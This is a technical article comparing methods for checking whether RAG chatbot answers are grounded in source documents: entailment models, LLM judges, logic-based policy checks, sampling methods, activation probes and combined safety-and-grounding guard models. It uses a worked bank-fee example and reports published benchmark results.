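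In one such case from Oumi's test, Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, and one of its three citations was a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986. Using only that page, a checker looking for one supporting sentence would have passed either year, while one looking for contradictions would have flagged either, so neither could have shown which year was right. A more useful answer would have been that the page gave both years, a claim the page does support.

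### How often people agree, and how often labels are wrong

People make mistakes even when the source and the rule are fixed. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues had two people label each of nearly 18,000 model responses. The pairs agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time at the level of individual passages. A third person reviewed cases where the two labels differed considerably.

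Raw agreement can overstate how reliable annotators are when nearly every statement is supported. *ragR* (2026), which presents a tool for building and testing RAG systems, reports an experiment in which two annotators agreed on 95.4% of 131 statements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.604. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 88%, and that the annotators achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over it.

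The paper reasonably attributes the low kappa to the small number of unsupported statements, not to frequent disagreement. But when unsupported statements are rare, even a useless checker can agree with people on most statements. In another experiment, the tool's automatic scorer agreed with people on 93.1% of statements, with a kappa of −0.010, slightly worse than chance.

Long sources make annotation harder. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds, after which each was right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six votes per sentence.

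Audits of finished datasets have found errors in both directions. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in AggreFact were wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, a newer collection, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After the team corrected labels and removed ambiguous cases, the number of unsupported examples fell from 869 to 693, while the number of supported examples rose slightly. Most of the corrections must therefore have been from "unsupported" to "supported", so the original annotators had more often been too strict.

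Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found the opposite problem in summaries of several sentences. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. They had five language models score each sentence separately and compared the scores with human labels for whole summaries. The human labels followed the average sentence score more closely than the lowest one for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three models on the other two. Annotators seem to have accepted summaries that were mostly right.

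In the part of LLM-AggreFact that doesn't come from CNN and Daily Mail articles, 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A person reviewed 28 of those sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. In the CNN and Daily Mail part, only 2% of the summaries labeled faithful contained a sentence that all five models rejected.

RAGTruth's original annotators also seem to have missed many hallucinations. Blue Guardrails relabelled 408 RAGTruth examples to make *ragtruth-plus-plus*, and the number of passages marked as hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. The new annotators may have applied a stricter rule, since carelessness alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold increase. Yu and colleagues reviewed a larger part of the dataset and reported 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels.

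These findings are compatible because someone who judges a single statement can insist on literal support and reject a fair inference, while someone who reads a long answer can overlook one bad sentence. However, Seo and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, used language models to choose which labels people should review, so their audits would mostly have missed errors that the models shared with the original annotators. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the labels their model had accepted and found more than 98% of them correct.

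Label errors also affect how checkers rank. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels, a small specialised checker from the *MiniCheck* project fell from second place to fifth, behind larger general models that had ranked below it.

Replacing human labels with a language model's can distort results further. Chen and colleagues had a language model label their TRIVIA+ data and found it was right 74.9% of the time. They then used those labels to test a detector that was also a language model, prompted with a few examples. The detector's F1 was 0.929 against the model-generated labels and 0.692 against the human ones, probably because the detector and the labelling model made many of the same mistakes.

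## How grounding checkers reach a verdict

The bank's fee list is enough to show how the main checking methods work. It says that a checking account costs nothing to open and $10 a month to keep. A customer asks about the costs, and the chatbot's answer contains three claims:

- Opening a checking account is free.
- Keeping the account costs $120 a year.
- Students don't pay the monthly fee.

Opening is free according to the list, and the $120 annual cost can be calculated from it. The chatbot made up the student discount, which isn't on the list. If the rule allows simple inference, a perfect checker would pass both costs and flag the discount.

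### Entailment models

An entailment model reads a source and a claim together and gives a probability to each of three labels: the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The model first computes a raw score z for each label. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label) = exp(z for that label) / sum of exp(z) over all three labels

The model should assign nearly all of the probability to "supported" for the free opening and label the student discount "neutral". If the chatbot had said that opening costs $5, the label should be "contradicted". The $120 claim is harder because the model has to multiply 10 by 12. A model that can't do this will probably label the claim "neutral", just like the invented discount.

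Many checkers then merge "contradicted" and "neutral" into "unsupported" and compare the probability of "supported" with a threshold. *MiniCheck* merged the labels because contradictions were rare in its benchmark. With merged labels, an operator can't tell a contradicted claim, which needs correcting, from a neutral one, which may be true and only need a better source.

When a source is too long for a checker to process at once, the checker has to split it into chunks, compare the claim with each and keep the highest score. This works if one chunk contains all the evidence. But if the $10 fee is in one chunk and a footnote that doubles it after the first year is in another, the chunk with the fee will support the $120 claim on its own.

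When *MiniCheck* tested older checkers in 2024, the entailment models had a balanced accuracy of 61.0% to 70.4%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Size didn't explain the differences. The lowest-scoring entailment model had 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the highest-scoring one, AlignScore, had 355 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA documentation that lists AlignScore as the fact-checking option in NeMo Guardrails, alongside Llama Guard for content safety.

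### Splitting an answer into claims

Many checkers first split up a chatbot's answer, because it usually makes several claims. A language model rewrites the answer as separate statements that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "it" with "the checking account". The checker then scores each statement and combines the scores.

If s₁ to sₙ are the scores of n claims, from 0 for unsupported to 1 for supported, the two common rules are:

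- **Minimum:** S = min(s₁, …, sₙ), so the answer is only as good as its worst claim.
- **Mean:** S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n, so good claims can make up for a bad one.

A checker that judged all three claims about the account correctly would score them 1, 1 and 0. The minimum score is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, uses the mean. *GSAR* (2026) describes the RAGAS faithfulness score as the fraction of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. Cloud APIM's *Faithfulness (Hallucination detection)* documents a filter that applies the same rule while a chatbot is running, with a default threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, the filter would block the answer about the account but pass a 15-claim answer with one invented discount, which scores 14/15, or 0.93. An answer of the same length with two invented claims would also pass, at 0.87.

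By default, the filter also counts as supported any statement that doesn't refer to the source, so that a chatbot can mix general knowledge with facts from documents. An invented claim about how many branches the bank has could therefore raise the answer's score.

The minimum rule closes the first gap, but false flags add up. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of supported claims. If its errors are independent and one flagged claim is enough to flag the answer, the probability that it flags a fully grounded answer with 15 claims is

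1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

About one in four perfectly good answers would fail. For three claims, the figure is about 6%.

An error rate of 2% is also optimistic. In *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), two commercial checkers wrongly rejected about 11% of supported claims on average across the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. At that rate, the same formula gives 83% for a 15-claim answer. The real figure would probably be lower, because errors within an answer tend to cluster and a fee list is easier to read than many of the benchmark's documents. Even so, an operator can't expect a checker's error rate per answer to match its error rate per claim.

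It's less clear whether splitting sentences into separate facts improves accuracy. *MiniCheck* split each sentence into two to four facts and required the source to support all of them. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, while the cost of the test rose from $107 to $212. The balanced accuracy of the project's own best model fell by 1.4 points.

Hobbs and Hinson found a larger benefit for summaries several sentences long. Their company, Genstrata, sells GauntletScore, which breaks a claim into parts and submits each part to more than one model. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 when it read each summary whole. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that this model got wrong. In eight of those cases, GauntletScore was right because it read one sentence at a time. AI agents,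 not people, did this error analysis.

These results are consistent, because a checker can verify a sentence with three facts in one reading but can easily miss a single wrong detail in a long summary that is mostly right. Zhang and colleagues found that people make the same mistake.

Because of its stricter reading, GauntletScore accepted fewer supported claims. On claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71% of those the source supported, while the same component model accepted 88%. It often rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. Such a checker might well reject the $120 a year.

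### Small trained checkers

Another way to improve on the older entailment models is to keep their design and change what they learn from. *MiniCheck* did this by having GPT-4 write training examples in which a claim needs several pieces of evidence. Applied to the bank, the main procedure would go like this:

1. Start with a claim, such as "keeping the account costs $120 a year".
2. Write two sentences that support the claim only in combination, such as "each charge for the account is $10" and "the bank charges customers once a month".
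3. Write a document that includes both facts, and label the claim as supported.
4. Write another document that leaves one of them out, have GPT-4 confirm that the claim no longer follows, and label it as unsupported.

A second procedure started from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarised them, and the developers then deleted one sentence at a time from the documents to see which facts in the summary lost their support. In both procedures, the model received the same claim with and without the evidence needed to support it, so it couldn't do well by judging whether the claim sounded plausible. This matters because an unsupported claim, such as one about a student discount, can sound plausible.

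The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The best resulting model had 770 million parameters and a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Running it on about 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. The smaller model's main weakness is that it returns a score without an explanation, so a bank that sees a low score for the whole answer can't tell that the student discount was the reason.

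Later models, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and IBM's Granite Guardian, follow the same approach. In 2026, several companies released what they call decision models, which answer a question by giving probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson report that these models held the top five places on the public LLM-AggreFact leaderboard on 15 November 2026. The best was nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs, with an average of 79.5%. GauntletScore, which uses two commercial decision models and a general language model, also reached 79.5%. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 78.5% to 80.5%, so differences of a few tenths of a point don't mean much.

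The benchmark has gained an eleventh dataset since 2024. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, which is 3.7 points above the best *MiniCheck* model. Most of the improvement comes from a few datasets. The score rose from 72.2% to 87.1% on the Wikipedia claims but fell from 69.9% to 67.6% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, it rose only from 59.0% to 60.4%, and guessing would score 50%. Wrong and ambiguous labels, like those in Seo and colleagues' audit, may partly explain the low scores, since they keep even a perfect checker from scoring 100%.

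### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the same job if it gets the source, the answer and an instruction to check the answer against the source. Engineers call this an LLM judge. It needs no special training, and an operator can change which inferences it accepts by rewriting the instruction.

The simplest judge outputs one word, such as "supported". Others write out their reasoning. For the $120 claim, a judge could write that the list gives $10 a month and that twelve payments make $120, and for the student discount, that the list doesn't mention students. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used a prompt that asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a reason and for the exact words that the source didn't support, or "none". The order of the reasoning and the verdict can matter because a language model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning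 written after the verdict can justify it but not change it.

Microsoft's groundedness check has two modes. The fast mode returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded", and the reasoning mode also explains which passages are ungrounded and why. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the reasoning mode for development.

Written reasoning can also look convincing and still be wrong. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a senior citizen who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot wrongly says that this isn't enough. The visit costs $35.75 with the ordinary 40% senior discount, a processing fee and tax. Paying with credits, which the park sells at $0.60 per dollar of value, lowers the total to about $35.34, even though it reduces the senior discount to 25%. Claude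 Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both reasoned at length and accepted the chatbot's answer.

The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on the task. An and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge answers to questions about policies with many conditions. Without extended thinking (reasoning that the model writes before it answers), Sonnet approved 35% of the correct answers and 6.3% of the incorrect ones. With extended thinking, it approved 55% of the correct answers and 8.8% of the incorrect ones.

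*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact at two levels of reasoning effort and found almost no effect on simpler claims. It also tested Jev, a decision model from a company called TypeSafe. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, a chatbot company.

| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
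|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

This was a weak test of reasoning because, even at high effort, Astra typically used only 21 tokens of hidden reasoning per claim and was instructed not to write any reasoning in its output.

Jev and Astra tie on balanced accuracy, but Jev passes many more unsupported claims and rejects fewer supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson saw the same pattern on a sample of 2,992 claims. Two decision models accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, while a general language model accepted 80% and caught 80%. A bank that worries most about invented discounts would prefer the general model, even though the balanced accuracy scores are close.

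If a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day with three claims each, checking them would cost about $1.40 a day with Jev and $268 with Astra at low effort. Do Rosario and Atef tried sending Astra only the claims that Jev was unsure about. This cut the cost to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy, though 19.2% of unsupported claims still got through. Sending Astra the same share of claims chosen at random did about as well on balanced accuracy, so Jev's confidence wasn't a very useful guide to its own mistakes.

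### Translating a policy into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks replace part of the model's judgement with a proof. The feature became generally available in August 2025, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It first uses language models to turn a document into a policy, instead of comparing an answer with the document directly. The policy consists of variables and logical rules about them, and the operator can inspect and correct it before using it.

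AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of parental leave. The rule is that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible:

(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

An employee says that she is full-time and has worked for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible for parental leave. Language models first translate the conversation into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, then looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. It finds none, so the claim is valid.

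If M is the policy, P the premises and C the claim, and ⊨ again means "entails", the main results are:

- **Valid:** M and P together ⊨ C.
- **Invalid:** M and P together ⊨ ¬C, so the claim must be false.
- **Satisfiable:** M and P together entail neither C nor ¬C, so the claim could be true or false.
- **Impossible:** M ⊨ ¬P, so the premises contradict the policy.

The solver can easily check the account's first two claims. Both are valid if the policy sets the opening fee at 0, the monthly fee at 10 and the annual cost at 12 times the monthly fee.

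The verdict on the student discount depends on how the policy expresses the fee list, and all three policies described here are reasonable readings of it. If the policy sets the monthly fee at $10 in all cases, the discount is invalid. If it sets the fee at $10 unless the bank waives it, the discount is satisfiable, because the policy doesn't specify whether students get a waiver. If it has no variable for students, the check may be unable to translate the claim.

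A variable missing from the policy is the most dangerous case, because a "valid" result covers only what the system could translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might return "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The system lists the parts it could not translate, but the operator has to review them.

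The solver's logic is sound, so most errors come from translation. To reduce them, AWS has several language models translate the conversation independently and compares the results for logical equivalence. If too few agree, the check reports that the translation is ambiguous. The models can still all misread a sentence in the same way. A wrong translation can also produce the right verdict by chance, so testing only verdicts would miss the mistake. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites a separate research project that trained a model to find such translations.

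AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for the feature. A paper by An and colleagues, first released in November 2025, shows why it matters how accuracy is defined. They measured what they call soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that wrongly approve an answer, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. Their final test checked 563 answers three times each and required three translations to agree. Soundness was 99.4%, with 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, but the check approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and only 42.4% of its verdicts were right overall.

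The low approval rate is partly a choice. With a single translation, the check approved 28.0% of correct answers, and soundness fell to 98.4%. AWS argues that in regulated industries a wrong approval does more damage than sending a correct answer back for revision or on to an employee. This is reasonable for a mortgage decision, but a bank could hardly withhold most of its correct answers about account fees.

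Language models generated the policies in that test, and no human corrected them. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. Wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test had only 62 examples, and the people making the corrections had seen some of them.

### Checking without a source

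Sometimes there is no document to check against. A customer may ask a general question, or the bank may not have written down its policy on students. The checker then has to look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer.

SelfCheckGPT does this by asking the model the same question several times. If the model knows the answer, its responses should agree, and if it is making something up, they should vary. For a claim c and N extra responses, one version of the score is

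score(c) = (number of responses that do not support c) / N

Suppose the bank's chatbot has no fee list and answers the question of whether students pay the monthly fee ten more times. Five responses say that they don't, three say that they do and two say that they pay half. Five of the ten responses therefore fail to support the original claim that students don't pay, so the score is 0.5.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of the answers instead of checking one claim. The checker groups responses that mean the same thing, usually by testing whether each entails the other. "Students pay nothing" and "the fee is waived for students" would go into one group. If p(Cₖ) is the probability of group k, which the checker can estimate from its share of the responses, then

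semantic entropy = −Σ p(Cₖ) ln p(Cₖ)

If ten responses fall into groups of five, three and two by meaning, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. It is 0 if all ten agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ in meaning. Grouping by meaning keeps different wordings of the same fact from being mistaken for uncertainty.

The hallucination check in NeMo Guardrails also compares repeated answers. In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues tested it with 20 questions that had no right answer, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 never declined to answer on its own, but the check intercepted 70% of the questions. Such questions suit the method well because a model trained on no text about an undersea city has no particular date to repeat across answers.

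SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy miss mistakes that a model makes consistently, because they measure only how much its answers vary. For example, many banks waive fees for students, so a model may have learned that this is normal and wrongly say so every time. All ten responses would then agree, and both methods would give a score of 0, as they would for a true answer. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, the probability that ten responses all repeat it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

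Retrieval can produce the same effect. In the earlier example of the outdated rate sheet, a model that reads the January sheet ten times will output 4% each time. A question with several good answers can cause the reverse error, because the responses can vary and all be correct.

Asking a different model could help if it doesn't share the false belief. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) suggests that whether it helps depends on what the other model knows. Models that hallucinated less in their own writing tended to be better at locating hallucinated passages. On one part of the paper's English test, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified hallucinations with 84.9% accuracy, and GPT-5.4 with 71.3%.

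Sampling methods may not be worth the extra computation for small models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors on two models with 3 billion parameters, a size that can run on a phone or laptop. A method based on wording, which needs little computation, did about as well as much more complex sampling methods. The ranking of detectors also nearly reversed between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 is a complete reversal. A detector that works well on one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

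### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a pattern in these numbers that tends to accompany hallucinations. It needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models that are available only through a company's online service. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) presents a related method that uses a model's attention (the part that relates words to one another) and needs neither task-specific labels nor repeated answers.

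Most probes read the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so they can work without a source. They may catch a mistake the model makes consistently, such as the student discount, but only if its activations differ between that claim and a true one.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, put the probe in a second model, which they call the observer. This brings the source back. The observer reads the fee list, the question and the chatbot's answer but doesn't write anything. The probe takes the activations from a middle layer of the observer, averages them over the words of the answer and gets a single list of numbers, h. It then computes

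P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is a list of weights and b a constant, both learned from 15,090 labelled answers in RAGTruth. Because the observer sees only text, the same probe works for any chatbot. Its output is one probability for the whole answer, so like *MiniCheck* it wouldn't identify the student discount as the problem.

The team also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. The four observers' verdicts had AUCs between 0.418 and 0.728, while the probe reading their activations had AUCs between 0.879 and 0.894. The team concludes that the activations contain information missing from the model's own verdict. That may be true, but some of the gap probably comes from the probe having trained on answers from the same benchmark, which the observers had not.

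### Results on the same data

Scores from different tests aren't comparable, because the tests use different datasets and definitions of a violation. Two tests ran several kinds of checker on the same answers.

In An and colleagues' test of policy questions, each method approved these shares of correct and incorrect answers. The balanced accuracies are calculated from their counts.

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Balanced accuracy |
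|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 14.9% | 1.8% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.4% | 6.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 73.1% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% | 74.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 21.1% | 82.6% |

AWS's product approved the fewest incorrect answers of these five, and SelfCheckGPT had the best balance. But the test favoured SelfCheckGPT because AWS made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for example by deleting a condition or changing "yes" to "no". When a model's sampled answers are correct, they will contradict the altered one. The test therefore contained few, if any, of the mistakes that a model repeats across samples, which sampling misses. An and colleagues acknowledge that the altered answers may not represent the errors that models make in practice.

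Rathmayr and colleagues used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, where models had made the errors themselves. They also measured the delay each check added. LettuceDetect, a small trained checker that two members of the team had developed earlier, marks the unsupported words in an answer.

| Checker | AUC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model as judge (3 billion parameters) | 0.661 | 41 ms |
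| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 131 ms |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 81 ms |
| Probe, 3-billion-parameter observer | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Probe, 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.894 | 198 ms |
| Larger probe combined with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | At least 198 ms |

The team measured MiniCheck's delay on a much older graphics card and the judge's on a separate machine, so those two delays aren't comparable with the rest. MiniCheck's AUC may be low partly because its developers built it to check one sentence at a time, and here it gave one score to each whole answer. Unlike LettuceDetect and the probes, it also hadn't trained on other answers from RAGTruth.

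That training may not transfer to a bank's chatbot. About 35% of the answers in the test contained a hallucination. For the two chatbots with hallucination rates near 10%, the probe's F1 was about 0.40 at the default threshold, compared with as much as 0.76 across all the answers. A bank whose chatbot rarely hallucinates would have to choose a new threshold using that chatbot's answers.

Delay may rule out a checker before accuracy does. A customer won't notice a check that takes a fifth of a second. Automated Reasoning checks take 5 to 15 seconds on average, according to An and colleagues, and they can't start until the chatbot has finished its answer. Semantic entropy requires several extra responses, and Rathmayr and colleagues cite a figure of five to ten times the computation needed to write one. Cloud APIM's filter calls a language model twice in sequence, first to split the answer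 into claims and then to judge them. A bank could accept such waits for a loan application, because an employee would take longer, but probably not for a question about a $10 fee.

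## Running toxicity and grounding checks in one layer

A bank that has chosen a grounding checker still has to run it alongside its filters for hate, violence and other harmful content. IBM trained one guard model to do all of this. Amazon runs separate checks behind a common interface, and the bank's developers decide which text goes to which check. In either design, one kind of check can affect the other.

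### One template for every risk

In Granite Guardian, as Padhi and colleagues describe it, every check uses the same prompt template, which has four parts:

- an instruction that gives the model the role of a safety agent
- the message to judge, along with any other text needed to judge it
- the definition of a single risk
- the question of whether the message is "harmful based on the risk definition", with an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No"

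To check an answer for violence, the software inserts the definition of violence into a template. To check groundedness, it inserts the definition of groundedness and the source document. Because both checks use the same general template, the software treats a wrong film date as a possible harm.

| Check | Supporting text | Text to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in a question | None | User's message |
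| Harm in an answer | User's message | Answer |
| Groundedness | Source document | Answer |
| Relevance of the retrieved text | User's message | Source document |
| Relevance of the answer | User's message | Answer |

The groundedness check leaves out the user's question, which short answers depend on. If a customer asks about a bond that pays 5% and the chatbot answers "4%", the check may pass the answer because 4% appears on the rate sheet next to a different account. A bank using this template should make its chatbot answer in full sentences.

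Each prompt contains one definition, so the bank needs at least two runs per answer, one for harm in general and one for groundedness. Using the same model for both saves memory, because the server loads only one set of weights, but it still has to run each check separately. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, the documentation for an early version, recommends the main models for uses such as monitoring and spot checks. For stricter limits on delay or cost, it suggests a classifier about 200 times smaller that detects only hate, abuse and profanity. A company could therefore have a model that can do both checks and still run a separate toxicity filter in live chats.

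IBM later removed the word "harmful" from the question. In the version released in April 2026, the model returns "yes" if the text "meets the criteria", according to Ollama's download page, *Granite Guardian 4.1*. This wording suits rules unrelated to safety. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* gives the example of a four-line poem and the rule that each line must start with a capital letter. The last line doesn't, so the model returns "no".

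Here "no" means that the text fails the check, whereas in a check for hate it means that the text passes. Mozilla.ai's guardrail software treats every "yes" as a violation and every "no" as acceptable, according to its documentation, *GraniteGuardian*, so the faulty poem would pass. The documentation tells operators to phrase their criteria as violations, such as "a line starts with a small letter". Under the same convention, a hateful answer and an ungrounded one both get the result "not valid", even though IBM's new prompt no longer calls either one harmful.

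### From "yes" or "no" to a risk score

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Granite Guardian's score comes from the probabilities for the first token of its reply. Padhi and colleagues take the 20 most probable tokens, add up the probabilities of those that contain "yes" in any capitalisation, and do the same for "no". The score is then

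risk = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.12 and "No" 0.18, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over other words. Then p(yes) is 0.72, p(no) is 0.18, and the risk score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. Ignoring the lower-case "yes" would lower the score to 0.77. The operator can set a different threshold for each risk.

The score expresses how strongly the model favours "yes", not how bad the violation is. In three worked examples from IBM's documentation for version 3.1, a list of things to hide in a friend's apartment to make it stink scores 0.995, the wrong date for Warhol's film scores 0.997, and a call to a software tool with a misnamed field scores 0.990. An employee who reviewed these flags from highest score to lowest would start with the film date.

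IBM's sample code also returns a score of exactly 0.5 when neither "yes" nor "no" is among the 20 most probable tokens. The code labels such a reply "Failed", but a filter that used only the score would treat it as an evenly balanced verdict.

### Results for harm and groundedness

In the 2024 tests, the larger of two Granite Guardian models, with 8 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.871 on harmful content. Llama Guard 2, the best of the dedicated harm detectors that Padhi and colleagues compared it with, had 0.841. Those figures pool several datasets. Granite Guardian had the highest AUC on three of eight individual datasets, and some version of Llama Guard had the highest on the other five. Those three datasets all take prompts from the Anthropic collection IBM had also used for training, which may have given Granite Guardian an advantage even if no test question appeared in its training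 data.

Granite Guardian's average AUC for groundedness over nine datasets was 0.854, compared with 0.873 for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which only checks groundedness. Nearly all of the difference comes from two datasets of one-sentence news summaries, where MiniCheck led by 0.098 and 0.071. Granite Guardian scored higher on four of the other seven datasets and lower on three.

These results show that one model can do both jobs respectably, but not whether learning one job helped or hurt the other. Granite Guardian and MiniCheck differ in their base models and training data as well as in the number of tasks. A proper test would train three copies of one base model, one on harm, one on groundedness and one on both, and compare them on the same data. Padhi and colleagues don't report such a test. The training labels for the two jobs also came from different sources, since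 people labelled much of the harm data and a language model wrote the wrong answers for groundedness.

Later versions provide some indirect evidence. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents version 4.1 as a direct replacement for 3.3. The 4.1 documentation compares four versions on the same tests. The figures below are for the mode without written reasoning. The safety column reports F1 scores, and the other two report balanced accuracy, with groundedness measured on LLM-AggreFact.

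| Version | Safety | Groundedness | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.709 | 0.64 |
| 3.2, 5 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.665 | 0.61 |
| 3.3, 8 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.761 | 0.74 |
| 4.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.760 | 0.79 |

Between versions 3.1 and 3.3, groundedness improved by about five points and safety by two, so grounding can improve without making safety worse. Between 3.3 and 4.1, safety fell back by two points while groundedness stayed level, and balanced accuracy on one test of custom rules rose from 0.458 to 0.844. Getting better at custom rules may have made the model less accurate on safety, but IBM also changed the base model, which could explain the drop just as well.

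Comparisons across the columns, or with the 2024 results, are misleading. F1 depends on how many of the test examples are violations, so 0.79 on safety and 0.760 on groundedness don't mean that the model is better at safety. The 0.854 for groundedness in 2024 is an AUC, and the 0.760 in 2026 is a balanced accuracy on a different dataset, so the lower number doesn't show that groundedness declined. Version 3.1 had an AUC of 0.86 on the older test and a balanced accuracy of only 0.709 on the newer one.

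The best specialist on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026 averaged 79.5%, about 3.5 points more than version 4.1. Version 4.1's accuracy also varies widely between datasets. Its balanced accuracy is 0.598 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, not far above guessing, and 0.883 on long answers to questions. Its scores change little when it writes out its reasoning first, with the groundedness average rising to 0.764 and the safety score falling to 0.78.

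### Separate adapters on one base model

In 2026 IBM also released its checks in a more modular form. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* introduces collections of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour for one task. Many of them use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If W is one of the base model's tables of weights, the adapter leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

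W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 table, it has 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, the adapter has 128,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. An application can therefore keep one large model in memory and switch between adapters.

IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* lists four:

- **Guardian Core** covers the familiar harms along with hallucinations in RAG and in tool calls.
- **Factuality detection** checks an answer against source texts that may contradict one another.
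- **Factuality correction** rewrites an answer that contains factual errors.
- **Policy guardrails** decides whether a situation complies with a written policy, and can answer "ambiguous".

IBM has given the harder factual tasks their own adapters but left the basic grounding check with the harm checks in Guardian Core. IBM's factuality adapter checks something closer to groundedness, because it compares answers with supplied texts, but it goes further than checking for support. If the bank's chatbot has retrieved both the January and the June rate sheets, the adapter is supposed to flag an answer of 4%, because that answer doesn't account for the June sheet.

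The correction adapter can replace a wrong figure with the correct one from a source document, such as a rate sheet. There is no equivalent adapter for harmful content, because source documents don't contain acceptable replacements for content such as threats.

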